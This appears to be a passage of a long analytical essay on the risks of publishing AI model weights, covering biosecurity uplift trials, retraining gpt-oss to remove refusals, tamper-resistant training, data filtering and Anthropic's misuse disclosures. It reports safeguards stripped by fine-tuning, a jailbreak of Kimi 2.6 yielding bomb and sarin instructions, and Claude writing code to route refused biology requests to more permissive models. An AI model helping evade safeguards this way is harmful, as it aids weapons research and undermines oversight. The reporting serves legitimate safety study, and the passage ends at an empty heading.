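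Four experts in biology and four in security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that good logistics could not make up for unworkable biology. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a combined score of 2.37. A simple average would have given it 2.88.

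| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| **2** | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| **3** | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| **4** | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| **Average** | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the internet-only teams, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No team produced a plan that the experts considered satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help plan a biological attack.

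With only four internet-only teams, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of model access from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Three extra teams, all with models, took part in the third scenario. Two knew little about biology or language models and scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third was skilled at getting around safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all the teams. Its members owed their success on the biology mainly to reading academic papers. Fewer experts judged their plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

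Mouton and colleagues also left their models' safeguards in place, and Model A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. That is a realistic test of a closed model but not of an open one, whose safeguards an attacker can remove for $200. Gopal and colleagues had removed the safeguards but, unlike Mouton and colleagues, had no internet-only group, so neither study measured how much releasing a model's weights adds to the risk.

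Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published a trial with GPT-4 at about the same time, and they too found no statistically significant effect. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both trials had too many limitations to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) adds that the early studies lacked well-defined criteria for uplift, the improvement in a person's ability to do harm. Without such criteria, readers can disagree about whether a small improvement is reassuring or alarming.

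### Marginal risk, step by step

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors, several of whom worked for organisations that publish open models, replied to the case for restraint. They argued that most studies of the danger had failed to measure marginal risk, because they did not properly compare open models with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They did not argue that open models were safe. They proposed six steps for measuring marginal risk and scored seven earlier studies against them. The table applies the steps to the experiment by Gopal and colleagues.

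| Step | Question | What Kapoor and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Who would do what? | Clear: an untrained person obtains or makes a pandemic virus |
| **Existing risk** | How likely is that without open models? | No analysis |
| **Existing defences** | What stops people now? | Partial: covers immunity and the scarcity of skilled people, but not controls on materials and equipment |
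| **Marginal risk** | How much do open models add? | No comparison with the internet, or with closed models whose safeguards have failed |
| **New defences** | How easily could society respond? | Proposes liability and insurance, with no evidence that they would work |
| **Uncertainty** | What does the analysis assume? | No discussion of how better models, or information already online, would change the result |

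Only one of the seven studies, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, completed all six steps. Among the other six, Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks described the danger of AI-written malware in broad terms, but did not show how common malware attacks already were or that open models had contributed to any.

The framework sometimes counts against openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned open model lets people without any skill make them of a specific person, and this had already harmed people. Since many image models could run on a phone, they thought it was too late to stop the models from spreading, and recommended acting against specially adapted models and the sites that distribute the images.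 They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because defenders could use the same tools. They acknowledged that this assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not shift the advantage to attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Seger and colleagues partly about what to do before there is enough evidence. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, and that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside the possibility of AI takeover. A developer that holds back a model only after harm is proven may publish something it can't take back, but requiring proof of safety first may mean never publishing anything. Better measurement narrows this disagreement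 but doesn't settle whether the burden of proof should fall on those who favor release or those who oppose it.

A developer also has to choose what to compare its model with. Before releasing its model Beam, Reflection ran a trial in which 20 people tried to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the purpose was to find out whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But comparing the two models can't establish that by itself, since both might help equally. And if every developer takes the last open model as its baseline, the risk can build up in small steps, as with the stages of GPT-2.

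### The US government's answer

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Department of Commerce for a report on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) delivered it on 30 July 2024. NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights for powerful general-purpose models, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA (2024) said in its fact sheet that open weights made AI tools available to small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals.

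Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA considered marginal risk. It found that it could not predict the abilities of future open models well, and that even with perfect predictions, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It therefore recommended collecting evidence first. The government should track how long open models took to match the best closed ones, decide what results would call for action, and keep enough experts on staff to judge them. If the evidence became worrying, the government could restrict access to models or reduce the risk in other ways, according to Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

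NTIA had not found that open weights were safe, though supporters of open models could fairly call its advice a victory. It admitted that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models. Its advice suited the models of mid-2024 and depended on someone doing the monitoring.

### What stronger models have changed

Mouton and colleagues limited their conclusion to the models of summer 2023, and it is now badly out of date. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models score between 55% and 61% on their own. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background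 develop biological weapons.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the reassuring assumption that a would-be attacker needs tacit knowledge, which people get from laboratory practice rather than from reading. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His success with chemistry doesn't show that novices can do virology, but it is a reason not to treat lack of training as a reliable defence.

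In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. This trial had the internet-only group that Gopal and colleagues lacked, and avoided much of the obstruction that RAND's teams had met.

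Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are compatible with models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The individual tasks were more informative. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

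So the models probably helped a little, but less than you would expect from their test scores. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. SecureBio and RAND later studied the transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. If novices failed partly because of that advice, and not only because they lacked manual skill, better models should help them more.

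*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, found a bigger effect on biology problems solved at a computer. According to the critical essay *Novice Uplift?*, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%, which is still low, and nobody in the study had to do any laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, which was higher than the experts' score but only about half what the newest models score alone. Some of that gap is because the novices used older models, but some may be because they didn't know what to ask or when to accept an answer. An AI agent that does more of the work itself would reduce that handicap. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), by Lee, Worland and colleagues, found that agents can already carry out the first steps of using specialised biology software.

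Trials of this kind are too slow to guide decisions about individual releases. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the laboratory trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The results came out about six months after the last session. Open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so by then the public could probably download models about as good as those in the trial. NTIA's plan to gather evidence first and act on it later works only if the evidence is available before the weights are released.

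One of the two predictions made by Gopal and colleagues has held up well. In October 2026 Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said a recent RAND study had found that open-weight models were quite comparable to frontier models in ability and that their safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove. The other prediction, that such models would be enough to give people pandemic weapons, remains unproven. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra stressed that information is only one small step, and that an attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. In August Guerra had told Axios, for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

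Few developers have done the testing that both sides asked for in 2023 and 2024. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

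## 2025: open weights return, and attempts to make them safe

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. According to Özcan and colleagues, R1 was comparable to a closed model OpenAI announced at about the same time. The year before, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead within months, and then an update to R1 brought DeepSeek close again.

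R1 posed a problem for both claims behind closed development. Keeping a model private does little to prevent misuse if anyone can download one that is nearly as good, and a developer with a rival close behind has little time for safety work.

Answering questions on Reddit on 31 January, Altman said OpenAI would build better models but "maintain less of a lead" than in previous years, Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reports. Asked about releasing weights, he replied, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here", and added that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy. He also said that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that a new strategy wasn't the company's highest priority, but the headlines left out these qualifications. Willison (2025) reproduces the full answer.

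Industry insiders who spoke to Fortune (2025) in April gave mostly commercial reasons for OpenAI's return to open weights. They said that businesses wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify staying completely closed as competitors caught up. Altman did not say that open weights had turned out to be safe.

Governments disagreed about how to handle open-weight models. Members of the US Congress reacted to R1 with alarm, as they had to the first LLaMA. Some proposals in Congress would have allowed open release only for low-risk frontier models and made it a crime to upload or even download others, according to *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay that opposes them. The White House moved towards openness. President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January, and by July a senior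 adviser was speaking in favour of American leadership in open-weight models. The European Union took a middle course with a voluntary code of practice, which advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. The code puts more weight on measures before release for open models, because their developers can't monitor much afterwards.

### The worst anyone could do with gpt-oss

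OpenAI had planned to release an open-weight model that summer, but in July it delayed the release for more safety testing. gpt-oss came out on 5 August 2025 and was the company's first open language model since GPT-2. The larger of its two versions has 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre graphics card. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so many hobbyists can run it at home.

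Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The unmodified gpt-oss was below High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company investigated further and concluded that an attacker could not fine-tune the model to reach High and that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

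In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as they could. Developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence about the safety of a model that anyone can retrain. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could alter a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch.

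They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. It remained about as capable as before. Then they trained one version on biology questions, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions.

The table shows the biology version's results. OpenAI had judged its closed model, o3, to be below High, and used a version of it that didn't refuse. The open models were DeepSeek's updated R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

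| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge that experts rarely write down** | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| **Finding errors in laboratory protocols** | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| **Long answers about biological threats** | Worse | No clear difference |
| **Diagnosing failed experiments** | Worse | Significantly better than all three |
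| **SecureBio's four tests, on average** | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not add much. If anything, they overstated the difference, because they didn't retrain the other open models and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because o3 was already close to OpenAI's High threshold in biology. It had beaten OpenAI's expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and in July OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model slightly weaker than o3 was therefore below the threshold but still close to it.

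The hacking results were more reassuring. The retrained model scored below o3 on every test, and neither could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level puzzles. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but it would probably deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system. Most of the failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking itself. Ordinary progress in AI agents would fix those faults, so the result applied only to models of about that strength.

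#### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked outside organisations to review its method rather than repeat the retraining, which it later said would have taken too many resources. One reviewer, METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including better checks on the protocol test and a clearer account of the attacker it had in mind.

The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but said this didn't change its conclusions.

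METR's main remaining complaint was about how OpenAI defined High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. METR therefore could not judge how dangerous gpt-oss would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold it, though it could judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous.

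#### A rising baseline

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI had measured its model against a changing baseline. As with the stages of GPT-2, a series of small steps could add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning and said developers should consider absolute risk as well as the risk a release adds.

OpenAI did consider both. The answer to its question about High stays the same as long as the threshold does, so the objection applies only to the comparison with other open models. But outsiders can't check that answer.

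Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The public would therefore have had something like gpt-oss by the autumn even if OpenAI had held it back. This supports the decision to release it, but also shows that one developer's caution achieves little when others don't share it. People have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed.

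### Meta's second thoughts

Meanwhile Meta, the leading American champion of open weights, was moving towards closed release. By August 2025 it had delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed. Meta had once praised open source as a way to "control our own destiny", but it now cited "novel safety concerns", according to AI Frontiers.

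That could be a good reason, since nobody has much experience with a model more capable than any before it. But because Meta hadn't published a safety assessment of its latest open models, outsiders had little basis for judging what had changed.

Rivalry alone doesn't explain Meta's move away from open release very well. Llama 4 had disappointed people, and in the model by Mladenovic and colleagues, a company that has fallen behind has the most to gain from openness. Safety concerns might explain the move, and so might a wish to earn money from models that were very expensive to train. In August, Meta and OpenAI seemed to be arriving from opposite directions at the same policy of publishing models that trail the frontier and selling access to the best ones.

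### Training a model to resist tampering

How closed a model needs to be depends partly on engineering. If a safeguard kept working after the weights were published, developers could release more capable models without giving up all control over how people use them.

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, when it has already learned nearly everything it knows. This late training tends to leave that knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, which more fine-tuning can remove.

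Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the safeguards last. In one version, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. Another version, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal activity when a harmful subject comes up.

Inventors often report that these defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. The best defences last several hundred steps when other people attack them, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Hossain and colleagues wanted a common test because each team had been choosing its own attacks and its own measure of success. They attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that researchers had hardened, and scored the answers to harmful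 requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (full and convincing compliance). They counted only attacks that left the model's general ability largely intact.

All 21 models, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack. So safeguards of this kind help against people who use a downloaded model unmodified, and may slow down an amateur, but they don't stop someone who is willing to retrain it. However, the score measures how readily a model answers, and a small model that answers everything may contain no dangerous knowledge.

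### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models that had nothing dangerous to reveal. The team, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, removed text about dangerous biology before training began, in two steps:

1. A program checked every document against a list of terms drawn from some 24,000 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look.
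2. A small language model read the rest and judged whether each was really about dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the team skipped this step and threw out everything that the list had caught.

The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and tested them on harmless questions related to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Models shown a list of options can often guess the answer from the wording. On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

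O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words. The models still resisted relearning it, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't undo the filtering either, whereas training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking.

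This is the best result so far for safety in public weights, and it has three important gaps.

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the passage, a person could find it without the model. But a model that explains the passage may still help someone who wouldn't have understood it otherwise.

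Filtering also does little about behaviour that requires no special knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a few documents, which a developer can remove, but can pick up a general willingness to be nasty from almost anywhere. If so, filtering may help against biological weapons but will do little about fraud or harassment.

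The last gap is that a patient attacker could train for longer than the tests did. The retraining attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, a tiny fraction of the budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their imaginary attacker. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text to train on, since the harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. A government could overcome that difficulty, though a lone extremist might not.

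Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way.

It is hard to know what other companies have tried. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the project, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford this research but were "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright. Bostrom had thought that sharing safety techniques was the least objectionable kind of openness. Here, commercial secrecy seems to have held back a technique that would be especially useful to developers of open models.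 Biderman's team published its code and models but withheld the dangerous text it had filtered out.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

A model trained without dangerous biology also lacks that knowledge when a vaccine researcher needs it. A developer could train a second model that includes it, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get both versions from one training run. The work comes from the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic.

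The researchers add a small group of extra weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. Training on general text updates the main weights as usual. Training on virology always updates the virology module, but the researchers freeze the main weights some or all of the time, so most of the virology knowledge ends up in the module. Deleting the module after training removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject, and leaving it in place gives a trusted laboratory the full version. Because each module can be kept or deleted, four modules give 16 possible versions of the model.

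To measure how much a model knew about a subject, Roland and colleagues worked out how far through its training an ordinary model would have been when it predicted text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means as good as the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means as good as that model halfway through. In a trial with children's stories, the modular model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module they had kept and 0.61 on one that they had removed. Models that had never seen the removed topic scored 0.65. (These scores are well above zero because much of the skill of predicting a story about a deadline is simply the skill of predicting English.)

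The results were similar for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an unusual programming language. The modular method did better than filtering when only half of the training data was labelled by subject. Filtering let half of the dangerous text through, and the filtered models scored 0.85 on the restricted subjects, against 0.60 for the modular model. In the modular model, the unlabelled sensitive text still went largely into the right module. This matters because nobody can label the whole internet correctly.

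This approach is attractive for open release because a developer could delete the few sensitive modules, publish the rest and offer the complete model only to vetted customers. Anthropic published a statement in July 2026 in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the work as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

So far the evidence is thin. The attackers in these experiments retrained the models on only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect that a more determined attacker would recover part of the knowledge. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, while the largest open models now have trillions. The method removed a larger share of the knowledge from bigger models, but Roland and colleagues caution that those models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They don't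 yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model on the market and may never do so.

Modules also don't help when dangerous knowledge is part of useful knowledge. Someone who understands how programs work understands a good deal about how they fail, so hacking may be harder to separate from programming than virology is from the rest of science. When Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the public Kimi K3.1 Pro, its score on a security test fell by less than ten percentage points. Nor do modules protect against theft of the complete model, because the thief gets the modules too.

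### Deciding when to publish

None of these methods makes every model safe to publish, and each developer currently decides for itself which ones are. One company can therefore publish a model that another considers too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues propose common standards with several tiers. Developers would have to meet stricter conditions for more capable models, and in the riskiest fields they might give the weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

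The right tier would depend on society's defenses as well as the model, so the standards could loosen as those defenses improved. For example, if companies that sell synthetic DNA checked every order, a model that knew a lot of virology would be less dangerous, and a developer might reasonably publish it. Adjustable standards make more sense than a permanent limit, but regulators would have to keep judging how well prepared society is, which may be harder than testing a model.

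Other researchers want an enforced gap between closed and open releases. A capable model would first be available only through an API, and developers could publish the weights of similar models only after a delay. This would give people time to learn what the model can do while its developer can still withdraw it. The delay's value depends on how fast defenders can act. A few months might be enough to fix many software flaws, but defending against a new virus could take years, as Amodei points out. Open models already trail closed ones by several months without any rule, so a short compulsory delay would change very little. A delay long enough to prepare defenses against a new virus would leave open models years behind.

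Critics think that would be a serious loss. An essay in AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which everybody rents the most useful technology from a few companies and can't inspect or adapt it. By August 2025 people had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. The essay argues that governments should allow open release by default and restrict a model only if the evidence makes them confident that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It adds that liability and licensing rules are much easier for closed developers to meet, because they can show who is using their models.

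Like NTIA's advice, that approach fails if good evidence of danger arrives only after the weights are public. But the essay accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside tests before release and a written justification for publishing. Amodei, who opposes a ban on open weights, also wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He notes that such testing would work only if it were global, which would require China's agreement.

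A defender of open models and the head of a closed company therefore share a fair amount of common ground, but they would still have to agree on which test result should stop a release. OpenAI told METR that it had set such thresholds for biology before testing gpt-oss, and METR was still asking to see them in October 2025.

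## 2025 and 2026: what control over closed models achieved

A developer that keeps its model weights private can monitor, refuse or ban customers. Since 2025, closed developers have published enough about how they use these powers for outsiders to judge how useful they are.

### What Anthropic caught

In May 2026 an automatic filter on Claude blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes weeks or months of fever and severe pain, to make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can help with vaccine design but can also make the virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the experiments at a military institute, so Anthropic's staff investigated further.

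They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid its location by sending traffic through American machines and used a service that doesn't keep customers' data. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, got partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, then rewrote the platform to send biology questions straight to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, with Claude editing the results.

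Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes this case and four others in biology.

| Research | What the filters did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Chikungunya virus** | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing and code for avoiding refusals |
| **Bird flu adapted to mammals** | Blocked it on stronger models | Data analysis and study planning, from two weak older models |
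| **Relatives of smallpox** | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken a virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| **Venoms** | Mostly allowed it | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them |
| **Toxins, for a national programme** | Mostly allowed it | Redesigned toxins and deliberately vague progress reports |

Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and did not claim that they meant any harm. It also said the cases were not evidence that Claude was about to help cause a biological attack. The disclosure shows that a closed developer can learn about research its own government might otherwise miss, but not that keeping the model closed stopped a weapon. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

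The bird flu case is the clearest success for the filters. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with models that Anthropic considers too weak for expert biology. In the last two cases, the filters worked as intended but still let the work through. Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic banned their accounts for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. It concluded that no filter can reliably distinguish good purposes from bad ones in advanced biology, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest abilities is to vet the users.

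Outside biology, Anthropic often caught people after they had done damage. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Another group used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further victims, so its activity appeared under a legitimate customer's account. In northern Yemen, a team writing missile guidance software test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. Claude's safeguards had blocked many of the team's requests, but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the team had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

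Some misuse can't be detected from any single conversation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked with at least 25,000 real ones, who believed the service was entirely human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Anthropic had to connect many accounts and conversations to notice the fraud, which requires keeping the data. This kind of monitoring conflicts with the privacy of honest customers, some of whom choose a service because it doesn't keep their data.

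In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Both disclosures give the number of people caught but not the number missed, and the September report says that its cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse.

### Why the record for open weights is missing

No developer of an open-weight model can publish a list like this for copies that other people run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that users can run downloaded models on private systems that nobody monitors. Researchers therefore can't directly compare the misuse records of open and closed models. If Anthropic publishes a long list of misuse and Moonshot publishes none, the reason may be only that Anthropic could monitor how people used its models.

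In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher in China used Claude to build software for jamming radar and choosing which air defences to attack first. Partway through, the researcher changed the default targets to 12 sites in Taiwan. The researcher also connected the software to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic could study and ban the use of Claude, but not the use of the second model.

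Tests give some idea of what an open-weight model would do for a malicious user, but not of how often people make such requests. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an earlier Moonshot model. CBS News reports that the model then gave instructions for making bombs and sarin. Mindgard told Moonshot about the results but had received no reply by the time of the report.

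### Glasswing, Mythos and Fable

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's stated reason was that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026). So Anthropic was trying to give these organisations time to fix flaws before others gained the same abilities.

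According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had used the time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations. This is the best evidence that a closed developer's lead can benefit people outside the company. However, the count comes from Anthropic, and it measures flaws found, which stay dangerous until somebody fixes them and users install the fixes.

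On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and kept Claude Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* says Anthropic describes the later 5.1 versions as one model with different safeguards. Fable refuses risky requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a weaker model, while Mythos answers more of them. An open-weight developer could not keep the two separate, because anyone who downloaded Fable could remove its safeguards and have something close to Mythos.

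Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic's September report includes no misuse of Fable or Mythos. That is encouraging, but the evidence covers very little time. Fable went on sale less than three months before the reporting period ended, and nobody could use it for part of that time.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior US officials that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, according to the newsletter article *Investor and Informant*. The next day the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no practical way to apply the order to a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. The government later lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a group of US organisations.

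Nobody could have recalled an open-weight model like that. But the recall also took the models away from people using them for defence, and about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse it. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained in Transformer that no rules described how the government could switch off such a model. The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Because developers can withdraw closed models, or be forced to, customers have to plan for losing useful models as well as dangerous ones.

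### The break-in at Hugging Face

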